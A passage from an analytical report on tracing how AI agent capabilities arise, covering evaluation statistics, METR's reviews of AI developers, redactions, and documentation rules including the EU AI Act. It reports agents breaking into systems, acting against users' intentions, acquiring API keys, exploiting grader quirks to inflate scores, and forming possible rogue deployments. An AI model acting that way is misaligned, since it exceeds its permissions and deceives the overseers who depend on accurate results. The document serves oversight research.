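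Few published comparisons come near these numbers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on 500 software tasks. The best and worst scores of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the model's randomness to zero didn't eliminate the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding agents and models using three runs of each, and the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

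Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Some tasks are hard for any version, and comparing results task by task removes that variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing results this way cut the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of models, which would reduce 4,200 tasks to about 2,000. Pairing doesn't help if every task is equally hard, or if the tester is repeating a single task. The required number is also easy to miscalculate. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% requires 1,028 tasks, but three of five common formulas and calculators lead to 515 if the user makes the obvious correction for pairing.

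Repeating each task also helps testers detect smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation in a model's answers to one question from the variation caused by the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable gap between two typical models is about 11 points if the tester compares only their overall scores. Comparing them question by question lowers it to 8. Averaging over many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4, but doesn't show whether the gap would hold on other kinds of tasks.

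When agents write their own skills, what they write also varies from one attempt to the next. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 results from papers on agents that improve their own prompts, skills and memories. The new method typically led its closest rival by 3.4 points, and only six results were averaged over more than one complete attempt. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming such a lead takes between 5 and 23 complete attempts per method, depending on the benchmark. On a set of command-line tasks, the usual ways of choosing the better of two skills were right about half the time, no better than chance.

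This weakens one field of the formation record, the evidence that a change worked. In the firm's entry for its skill, the gap is 7 of 10 practice shops against 3 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five.

### What "does the skill help?" can mean

Even with enough runs, a test may answer a different question from the one its reader has in mind. In September 2026, a critical review examined what evaluations of tools and skills actually estimate. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, analysed the designs of 35 studies in detail and found that studies often describe different comparisons in the same words. The main ones are these:

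| Question | Test that answers it |
|---|---|
| Should we switch this skill on? | all tasks, with and without the skill |
| Is this skill, or this way of choosing skills, better than another? | swap one for the other and keep the rest |
| Is it worth the extra computation? | give both versions the same spending limit, fixed in advance |
| Does listing a skill change anything if the agent never opens it? | compare no skill, the description alone, and the full skill |
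| Does opening it help at this point in a job? | restart from a saved point, once with the skill opened and once without |
| Which tasks does it make worse? | many runs of each task, with a margin of error for each |
| Does a library still help as it grows? | several versions of the library on the same tasks |

The 16.6-point gain on SkillsBench answers the first question for skills that people had picked for each task. A firm can't use it to predict how its agent will perform when the agent has to choose from a large library. In one study that Zhang describes, the skills in small sets had each helped on their own, but expanding the sets to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points.

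Accounting for computation can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Another study in the review compared three add-ons for web agents with a plain agent. When the researchers let the plain agent take 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed the page text it read, it matched or beat all three add-ons overall, often using less computation. The add-ons may still have helped the agents they were built for, but a buyer could have got the same result by making those two changes to a plain agent.

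Zhang shows that comparing only the runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same tasks without it can be badly misleading. Suppose a skill is useless and an agent succeeds half the time with or without it. If the agent opens the skill only in runs that are going well, and all of those runs succeed, the success rate is 100% in those runs and 50% in runs without the skill. The skill then appears to add 50 percentage points.

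Zhang alone chose the studies and did so to illustrate design problems, so the review can't show how common each mistake is. The counterexamples are arithmetic, so they don't depend on which studies Zhang chose.

### Where skills help and where they hurt

An average gain can hide many losses. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) tested three agents on 486 office tasks, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries. With the libraries, agents succeeded in 553 cases where they had failed without skills, and failed in 324 cases where they had succeeded. Only 3 of the 18 comparisons between a library and no skills showed a net gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three were gains of 11 to 12 points by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on spreadsheet tasks.

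Some of the 324 tasks failed by chance, not because skills made them harder. Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, and some successes would have become failures on a rerun with nothing changed. By Zhang's arithmetic, if an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task and the skill has no effect, a quarter of the tasks will appear to get worse and another quarter will appear to get better. Running each version three times and comparing the averages would still make 34% of tasks look worse.

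The individual cases are more convincing. One task asked how much US spending on public works had changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, an agent correctly read the 1934 figure as 549 and got the right answer. With skills, it followed their instructions and used 949 instead, so its answer was wrong even though it subtracted correctly. Tank and Nama attribute 59 of the 81 losses on financial documents to this kind of error, in which a skill leads the agent to misread the question or use the wrong data.

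In another case, the agent failed in the same way under all three libraries without opening any skill. Its wrong answer was consistent with the words "revised" and "customs" in the skills' descriptions, which are always in the model's input. Descriptions of unopened skills seemed to help more often than they hurt. But one researcher assigned all the labels, and nobody ran a version with the descriptions alone, so the influence of the descriptions is still a hypothesis. If it is right, an investigator who checks only which skills the agent opened will miss some of what changed its behaviour.

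Other studies give some idea of when to expect losses:

- **A skill that matches the task.** In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents got a skill suited to the job and their success rate rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. Of 300 paired runs, 46 failures became successes and 21 successes became failures.
- **A skill written for a stronger agent.** In *Skill Transfer* (2026), such a skill lowered one weaker model's score on spreadsheets from 48.0 to 39.5, but raised another's from 15.5 to 25.5. That second model got worse on office documents, falling from 17.1 to 8.6.
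- **A skill drawn from a whole task.** In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), these skills lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and 4.1 when written as code. Text skills drawn from smaller steps helped on all three benchmarks.

### What a tester needs to rerun an old version

An outsider who wants to test which of the firm's four changes produced an ability needs a budget, permission to vary one part at a time, the old environment, and old versions that still run, though the old environment and versions can disappear.

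| What the tester needs | After the provider retires the model | After an outside service changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | out of reach, unless the provider keeps them running or has published them | still usable |
| Old harness, prompt, skills and memory | the files survive, but only another model can use them | still usable, though steps that call the service may fail |
| Old environment | the test machine survives | the service as it was in June is gone, unless someone saved a copy |
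| Way of scoring the runs | survives if someone kept the program, or the model that did the scoring is still available | may fail if it depends on the service |

Once the model is gone, the tester can still try the skill with a newer model, but that won't show what the skill did for the original model in June. A saved environment lasts longer than the model. Zhang and colleagues ran their Lean tests against one fixed copy of Mathlib, a mathematics library that changes fast. They warn that any such copy goes out of date, but a tester rerunning an old experiment needs the old version.

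Testers can use saved responses in place of a service that has changed, with some loss. Zhang's review describes a benchmark, StableToolBench, that replaced live services with stored or simulated responses and kept 765 of its 1,100 tasks. Its scores are repeatable but apply only to those tasks and responses. A tester also can't change one part of an agent and assume that the rest of an old log would have stayed the same. The review also covers a study in which swapping the model partway through a run changed 61% to 94% of the later actions, and only 3% of the replayed states were still valid. So the tester has to restore a starting point and let the agent continue from there, as Anthropic did when it restarted Mythos 5.

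Errors in the scoring program are easy to overlook and can distort these comparisons. Tank and Nama's scoring program couldn't calculate some modern spreadsheet functions, so it marked 226 correct outputs wrong. Fixing this raised one agent's scores with skills by 11 to 13 points, far more than the skills had seemed to add. Tank and Nama published corrected scores only for the runs with skills, so their figures don't show how much the fix would have raised the agent's scores without skills.

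The firm can let a tester change its prompt, skills and tools, but only the model provider can restore old weights or its own hidden instructions. A security test also needs the client's consent. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, detecting the three-point drop without pairing would take about 3.6 billion tokens, while running each of the firm's 16 versions 100 times would take about 0.7 billion.

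### Testing the product or knowing its history

Some people hold that safety doesn't require knowing which change produced an ability. They argue that an ability to break into web shops does the same harm however the agent got it, so evaluators should test the complete system as hard as they can. Interactions between changes support this view, because nobody could have predicted the 60% in the two-change example from knowing that the prompt alone added 5 points and the skill alone added 10. Testing the complete system also works when the firm has lost its records or lied in them, and it requires testing only one version, while an investigation of causes may require testing sixteen.

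Others reply that a test can miss an ability that an agent has. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of its tasks with one try at each and 52.9% with five. If an agent can do something dangerous one time in a hundred, 50 attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. More attempts would reduce that risk, but they would not make up for a missing part. An evaluator who received the agent without its new skill would measure 25%, however many times they ran the test. If they had a history that listed the skill, they would know to put it back and test again.

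The second argument for keeping records of how a model was trained is that developers may train later models the same way, as OpenAI did with its goblins. Testing each new model would catch a repeat only after training ends.

Both sides are right about different questions:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Can this version do the task in this set-up? | tests of the finished system |
| Does a failed test mean that the ability is absent? | more tests make it likelier; history suggests which set-ups to try |
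| Would withdrawing the skill remove the ability? | a test without the skill |
| Which change produced the ability? | history to list the changes, then tests of old versions |
| Did anyone approve that change? | history |
| Could another system gain the ability in the same way? | history for the route, then an attempt to repeat it |

For a decision on whether to release a version today, test results should count for more than the agent's development history, because an agent can be dangerous even if its history shows no problems. But a firm that didn't record that history can't recreate it later, though it can still run more tests.

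Zeng and colleagues investigated some large gains that agents had made by rewriting their own prompts and skills. In each case, they picked the one instruction in the rewritten text that seemed most responsible and gave the original agent only that instruction. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Most of these instructions exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8, so the agents had acquired almost none of the new ability that the original scores suggested.

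## What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

Outside reviewers need access to read a company's change log or rerun its old versions, and so far the companies have decided how much to give. The best public record of what they have allowed comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk claims five times between October 2025 and November 2026 and also assessed agents at Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was mostly asking whether current models were dangerous, and most of what it learned about how those models had developed came from follow-up questions.

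### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | What a reviewer can learn about how an ability arose | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | roughly when the product began to succeed at a task, if somebody kept testing it | which part changed |
| Programming interface | whether a given model version can do the task with the reviewer's own prompt, harness and skills | retired versions and the provider's hidden instructions |
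| Internal model with raw reasoning | what an unreleased model can do, and how it goes about the task | the training behind it |
| Weights | whether the ability survives without the company's prompts and filters; with several checkpoints, roughly when it appeared | the data, the rewards and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training records | which data and rewards came before a change in behaviour | proof of cause, unless someone trains the model again |
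| Staff interviews | why people made a change, and what they tried first | whatever staff have forgotten or never knew |

A reviewer can have access to something in a lower row without having access to the rows above it. An hour with the engineer who chose a reward could explain more than the weights would. OpenAI needed training records to trace where the goblins in its models' output came from.

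A reviewer of the web-shop agent would need material from both the model provider and the security firm, because neither could explain the other's part. Interface access to both versions of the model would be enough to measure what the provider's new weights added, as long as the reviewer also had the firm's harness, prompt and skill.

### Follow-up questions about training

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. METR read Anthropic's report without redactions, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic's answers remain confidential.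 Several of the assumptions were about training, for example that no earlier checkpoint had deliberately done badly on tests.

In one answer, Anthropic indicated, apparently in good faith, that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded or penalized for its reasoning during training may write reasoning that is a poor guide to its behaviour. METR asked for details, which led Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

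METR wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much training had scaled up between models. Those estimates were part of the case that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

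For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, in March 2026, Anthropic supplied the five passages it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the answers were about the model's history:

- **Training tasks.** Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had checked whether those looked any worse than the rest. With this and other details, METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one.
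- **Changes since Opus 4.5.** Anthropic argued that the two models were similar enough for the older one's behaviour to be reassuring. After learning privately what had changed in scale and training, and running its own tests, METR thought the differences might be too large for that.
- **Refusals.** Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause to METR, which dropped its objection.
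- **API keys.** The model had a tendency to acquire API keys, the credentials that give software access to a service. Anthropic said that this tendency had no clear source.

The public learned that the refusals had an explanation, but not what it was. The case of the API keys is more worrying, because the company had all the training records and still could not say where an undesirable behavior had come from.

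METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. One of its two main objections was that Anthropic had little evidence of any upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

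METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, Anthropic had not yet found the January test in which an early version of the same model broke into a real organization's systems. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched thoroughly. METR had made much the same point in the 2025 pilot, where it advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

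The third review was the most critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, considered whether Opus 4.6 might automate research in some field and so lead to a catastrophe. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic's evidence included another staff survey. METR thought the survey had too few participants and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because its own tests also suggested that the risk was very low, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. The review was about what the model could do, and METR did not try to explain how the model had learned to do it.

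### Four companies and one break-in

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was its first assessment of several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with much private information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the AI was improving. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to stop. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

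METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A series of such assessments would let people outside the companies estimate to within some months when agents gained an ability, which they can't do now, but it wouldn't identify the change that produced the ability. Readers also can't tell from the first report which company's agents were furthest ahead, because METR tried not to invite comparisons.

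In the summer, OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, instead of the two METR had planned. After the first visit, the researchers questioned how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back. After the second, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and provided more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, but a small fraction of the activity was still missing.

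OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI also excluded earlier incidents from training, its own investigation, and its planned fixes. The researchers could therefore describe in detail what the agents did that July and how they reasoned about it, but not how training produced models that behaved this way. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

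Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR covering its own four incidents. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing the files for METR.

### Closer access, heavier redactions

The next review, in October 2026, involved much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

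Just over two weeks later, METR published a closer examination, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In an accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

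Of all these reviews, the November assessment is the closest to a study of how capabilities form, because a company whose AI speeds up its research will probably gain new capabilities sooner. But it measures the pace of the whole company's work, so tracing the origin of one particular capability would require different evidence.

The redactions are also a bigger loss here than in an ordinary audit. People accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the invoices partly because accountants agree on how to examine them. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't try other interpretations without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), who was one of the METR researchers at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a related argument in *Evidence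 about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control.

### Why developers keep these records private

**Security.** A detailed history of an agent would list its permissions, safeguards and known faults, some of which might still be unfixed. Anthropic gave protection against misuse as one of its two reasons for redacting the 2025 report, and METR accepted that reason.

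Privacy is a strong reason not to publish records of runs, but a weaker reason to withhold a log of the company's own changes, which needn't contain customers' data.

**Trade secrets.** Anthropic's other reason in 2025 was commercial sensitivity, and in March 2026 it labelled four of its five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The reason Anthropic gave in November also has a safety side. Publishing a record that reveals how to speed up AI research would help every other developer go faster, including careless ones. People who want AI development to slow down should take that seriously. But a company would want to keep the same information from its rivals anyway, so it gives up nothing by making this argument.

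METR thought that most of the redactions in the first two reports were reasonable, because the missing passages would have told the public little about how risky the models were. Those passages would have been far more useful to a reader interested in how capabilities form. The cuts in the 2025 report covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and its internal research, which together make up most of what a history of a model would contain. Likewise, in its March review, METR had to change only one passage, which revealed too much about the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

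### Copying an agent from its visible work

Developers also worry that a competitor could use their records to copy an agent. Specialized agents can be very valuable. Lyu and colleagues give the example of Harvey, a company that sells agents for legal work and reached a valuation of $11 billion in March 2026. They tested how much a copyist could do with only an ordinary customer's access.

In the experiments, the copyist had a much weaker agent, built on a model whose weights are public. For each of 20 kinds of job, it obtained one successful run from the stronger agent and kept what the service showed its customers, such as tool calls, intermediate files and checks of the result. It compared this run with its own agent's failures and rewrote the weak agent's skills to spell out the missing steps. The weak agent's model, harness and tools stayed the same. On 29 new tasks of each kind, the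 copies' average pass rate ranged from 70.8% to 83.7% across eight pairings of strong and weak agents. The copies recovered more than 80% of the stronger agents' advantage.

In another test, the weak agent's pass rate was 43.3% when the copyist rewrote the skills without seeing the stronger agent's successful runs, and 71.3% when the copyist could use them. Records of runs are useful to competitors, so a company has good reason not to publish thousands of them.

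The study gives much less support for withholding other records from a reviewer. The copyist never saw the stronger agent's weights, hidden prompts or private reasoning, so refusing to show a regulator the change log would not have stopped the copying. The skill files alone were also of little use, since the weak agent still failed most tasks when it had the stronger agent's actual skills. A log of each change's date, author and test results would probably help a copyist even less. The riskiest entry would be the reason for the change, because a competitor could learn exactly what to fix from a note such as "Version 2 tried only one account".

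None of this applies to training records, because the copyist changed only skills. A training recipe could be very valuable to a rival with the computers to use it, and Lyu and colleagues' results neither support nor weaken that concern.

Preventing this kind of copying conflicts with letting customers check an agent's work. Services display tool calls and test results so that customers can see what the agent did. The defences Lyu and colleagues tested were only partly effective, and a company that hid everything would leave its customers with no record of their own.

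### Showing a reviewer what the public can't see

Most of these objections are to publishing the records. They are weaker against showing the records to a few people who have agreed to keep them confidential, and companies have already tried some ways of doing that.

The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, where they could read unredacted transcripts and question staff. Their main difficulty was time. Six days was barely enough to review one week of activity, and each transcript was so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also misread some of the evidence. The messages of the agents under investigation kept mentioning "PHASEONE", which the investigators took for a stage of a project until they learned, on their third visit, that it was an agent's name. Reviewers would need to stay much longer to investigate several months of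 training.

**A secure room** would be a stricter version of the same arrangement. The reviewer would read the records on a computer with no outside connection and leave with notes that the company had checked for secrets. This could suit training data and reward scores, which are too sensitive, and often too large, to send out. To test which change produced an ability, the reviewer would also need the old checkpoints and enough computing power to run them there.

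In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic tried redacting records and having METR independently check the redactions. METR compared the full and redacted versions and assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. The public version marked each cut. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added some information about what it had shared on the scale of training.

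This method could work well for a change log. The security firm might publish an entry stating that its agent wrote version 3 of the order-access skill on 19 May and that no one reviewed it, along with a hash of the skill's text but not the text itself. An outside reviewer could read the text and confirm that it matched the hash. The public would learn that the skill had not been reviewed without getting instructions for testing web shops.

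But reviewers can check only what was cut from the documents they receive. METR noted in March that Anthropic had privately told it various things that appeared in no version of the report, and that METR had not considered whether leaving them out was appropriate. The same problem arose at OpenAI, where the researchers had to ask how the company had chosen their data. Reviewers should therefore get a list of everything that exists, such as every training run or every version of a skill, and choose which records to read.

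### Who pays, who chooses and what follows

Following its usual policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. METR also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as providers of access and tokens. Free access is less of a conflict of interest than a fee would be, because METR's staff can't take it as personal income. But METR would find it very hard to do its work if the companies stopped providing it.

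The companies have also decided whether to have a review at all, and often what it covers. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company withdraw without any announcement until that company had approved the use of its private information. A company that disliked where the review was going could therefore have left without the public knowing it had taken part. Proposals to make outside testing compulsory would remove that option, but would still need to specify who picks the tester.

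Companies' control over what METR could publish has varied:

| Review | What the company could do | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | review the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | nothing |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | redact passages or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point |
| Four companies, May 2026 | redact or anonymize its own private information, or withdraw silently; no right to approve the report | METR left out some supporting details |
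| OpenAI, August 2026 | redact private information | at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some figures removed |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | redact passages or veto the whole review | minor wording and clarifications |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had | most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR said in March that it wanted to end vetoes, and by November it largely had. The October review was an exception because its reviewers started before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. Redactions grew over the same period, probably because METR was seeing more sensitive material.

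Companies also influence reviewers in ways that don't depend on formal control. METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. At OpenAI, it knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases. Its unusual openness about its incentives is a reason to trust its good faith, but the next reviewer will have the same incentives and may not disclose them.

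Unfavourable findings have usually led to a better report. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 after METR's first draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the earlier one, which describes the report as METR first received it. After the critical review in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise that report as well. Such revisions improve only the documents. METR could recommend more monitoring or better tests, but Anthropic could decide whether to follow the advice.

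In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. It may have agreed simply because the risk was low, but in two of the reviews it relied on what had happened since the model's public release. No such evidence would exist for a model that a company uses only internally, so the reviewer would have to rely almost entirely on what the company chose to share.

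## What documentation customs, standards and laws require to be kept

An outside reviewer can read only the records that someone has kept. Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to keep, guided by documentation customs that date from about 2018, though a few laws now limit that choice. Most of these customs and laws assume that a company finishes a dataset, model or product, documents it and releases it, but an agent that rewrites its skills between jobs doesn't fit that pattern.

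### From datasheets to system cards

The custom began with datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed that datasets come with datasheets, as electronic components do. The sheet explains who collected the data, how and for what purpose, so that a developer can judge whether the dataset suits a new use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to trained models. A model card lists the model's intended uses and reports test results by group, because a face classifier with a good average score may still do badly on darker-skinned women.

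*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out an audit of how a company builds its product. The company's own staff carry it out before release to check whether the project followed the company's stated principles. They collect the resulting documents in an "algorithmic design history file", an idea borrowed from medical devices, whose makers must document how a design developed. The file is a close precedent for a formation record, but the audit centres on the release, and much of the change in an agent like the security firm's happens afterwards.

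*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed ways for outsiders to verify developers' claims, including third-party audits and standards for audit trails in safety-critical systems. Such standards were still being finalized when Zhao and colleagues checked in September 2026. The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

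Companies developed the system card, a long report that accompanies a major model release. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards are far more detailed than the short model cards of 2019, and they cover safety tests and safeguards as well as the model. But they describe a system around the time of its release. Even a fully accurate system card for Claude Opus 4.6 might not have helped a Claude Code user in March 2026, because Anthropic changed the effort setting and the handling of old reasoning after the model's release.

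Harnesses change far too often for anyone to write or read a new card of that length after every change, so each change needs a short entry that software can fill in.

### Bills of materials and "capability opacity"

Security engineers already have a format, the software bill of materials (SBOM), that lists the packages in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a package, the program's users can check the list to see whether it affects them. Newer variants, called AI-BOMs and ML-BOMs, add details of the model and its training data.

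In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) argue that these lists omit the most important fact about an agent: what it is allowed to do. An SBOM may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether it can email a stranger without approval. They call this gap "capability opacity", meaning that no structured document shows what the agent can reach, remember, alter or pass to other agents, or what evidence its actions will leave. "Capability" here mostly means permission, so an agent with a browser and no restrictions may be highly capable in this sense and still fail every task.

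Their own bill of materials has fields for prompt hashes, tool descriptions and permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps and logging. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents and scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the records each agent keeps. On a scale of 0 to 100, coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

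Two of their other results are less impressive than they look. AgentRiskBOM covers 14 of 16 features, while the older formats cover between one and two, but Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 features, and most are things the older formats were not designed to list. Their comparison software also detected all 33 changes they made to the files, such as an added tool or a disabled log, but each was to a field that the software compares, so it could hardly have missed any. As they acknowledge, the format depends on accurate declarations. It has ten groups of fields but none for skills, so it is unclear where version 3 of the web-shop skill would go.

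An inventory like this describes a single date. To keep a history, the owner has to issue a new inventory whenever a part changes, including when the agent changes it, link it to the previous one, and record who made each change, why, and on what evidence. As with any log, an auditor would also need an independent record to establish that no inventory is missing.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

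The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on documents and logs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, contains the rules as amended in July 2026. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Most of these were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

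A company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants must write technical documentation before release. The documentation must explain the design choices, state where the training data came from, and include signed and dated test reports. The company must then keep it up to date and describe any "relevant changes" it makes to the system over the years. This last requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring a formation record, but it is a single line and doesn't require a date, an author or evidence for each change. It also covers only changes the company makes, so if the agent rewrites its own skill while working for a customer, the company may not have to describe the change.

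Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and spot a "substantial modification". For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, the Act lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the recruitment agent, so its provider could plausibly comply with logs that omit the arguments of tool calls or the version of the skill in use.

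The definition of a substantial modification leaves another gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it is a change after release that the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider might state in its first assessment that the agent will write skills, then treat each new skill as foreseen. The documentation must describe planned changes in detail, so whether the provider can do this depends largely on how specific the authorities expect that description to be.

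Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. It doesn't require a record that they did any of this.

The retention periods fit badly with agents that learn from their work. A provider has to keep documentation for 10 years but logs for as little as six months, if that suits the system's purpose. If a recruitment agent writes a skill in January, the provider may be able to delete the log of that run in July, even if the agent is still using the skill in December. The 10 years also run from the system's release, so a provider might have to keep the record of a change made in the ninth year for only one more year.

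Some less prominent provisions would help an investigator more:

- **Suppliers.** The provider and the companies that supply its model, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Such a contract could settle in advance who logs which part of a tool call. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty doesn't cover free open-source tools, which many agents use.
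- **Incidents.** After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An agent that keeps rewriting its skills could destroy the same evidence without any investigation, so a careful provider would save a copy at once.
- **Inspection.** National authorities can obtain documentation and logs, and full access to training data where they need it. They can see source code only if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient. A rejected job applicant can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but the Act doesn't entitle them to the logs.

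Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An authority would need to know how an older agent has changed to decide whether it has lost its exemption, but the provider of an exempt system has no duty to document changes.

Many agents will never come under these rules. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system that certifying bodies can assess, but this adds no logging requirements for agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, and testing web shops for security flaws probably doesn't qualify. If so, the security firm would not have to keep any of the records described so far, although the provider of its model has duties of its own.

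### Models and the European code of practice

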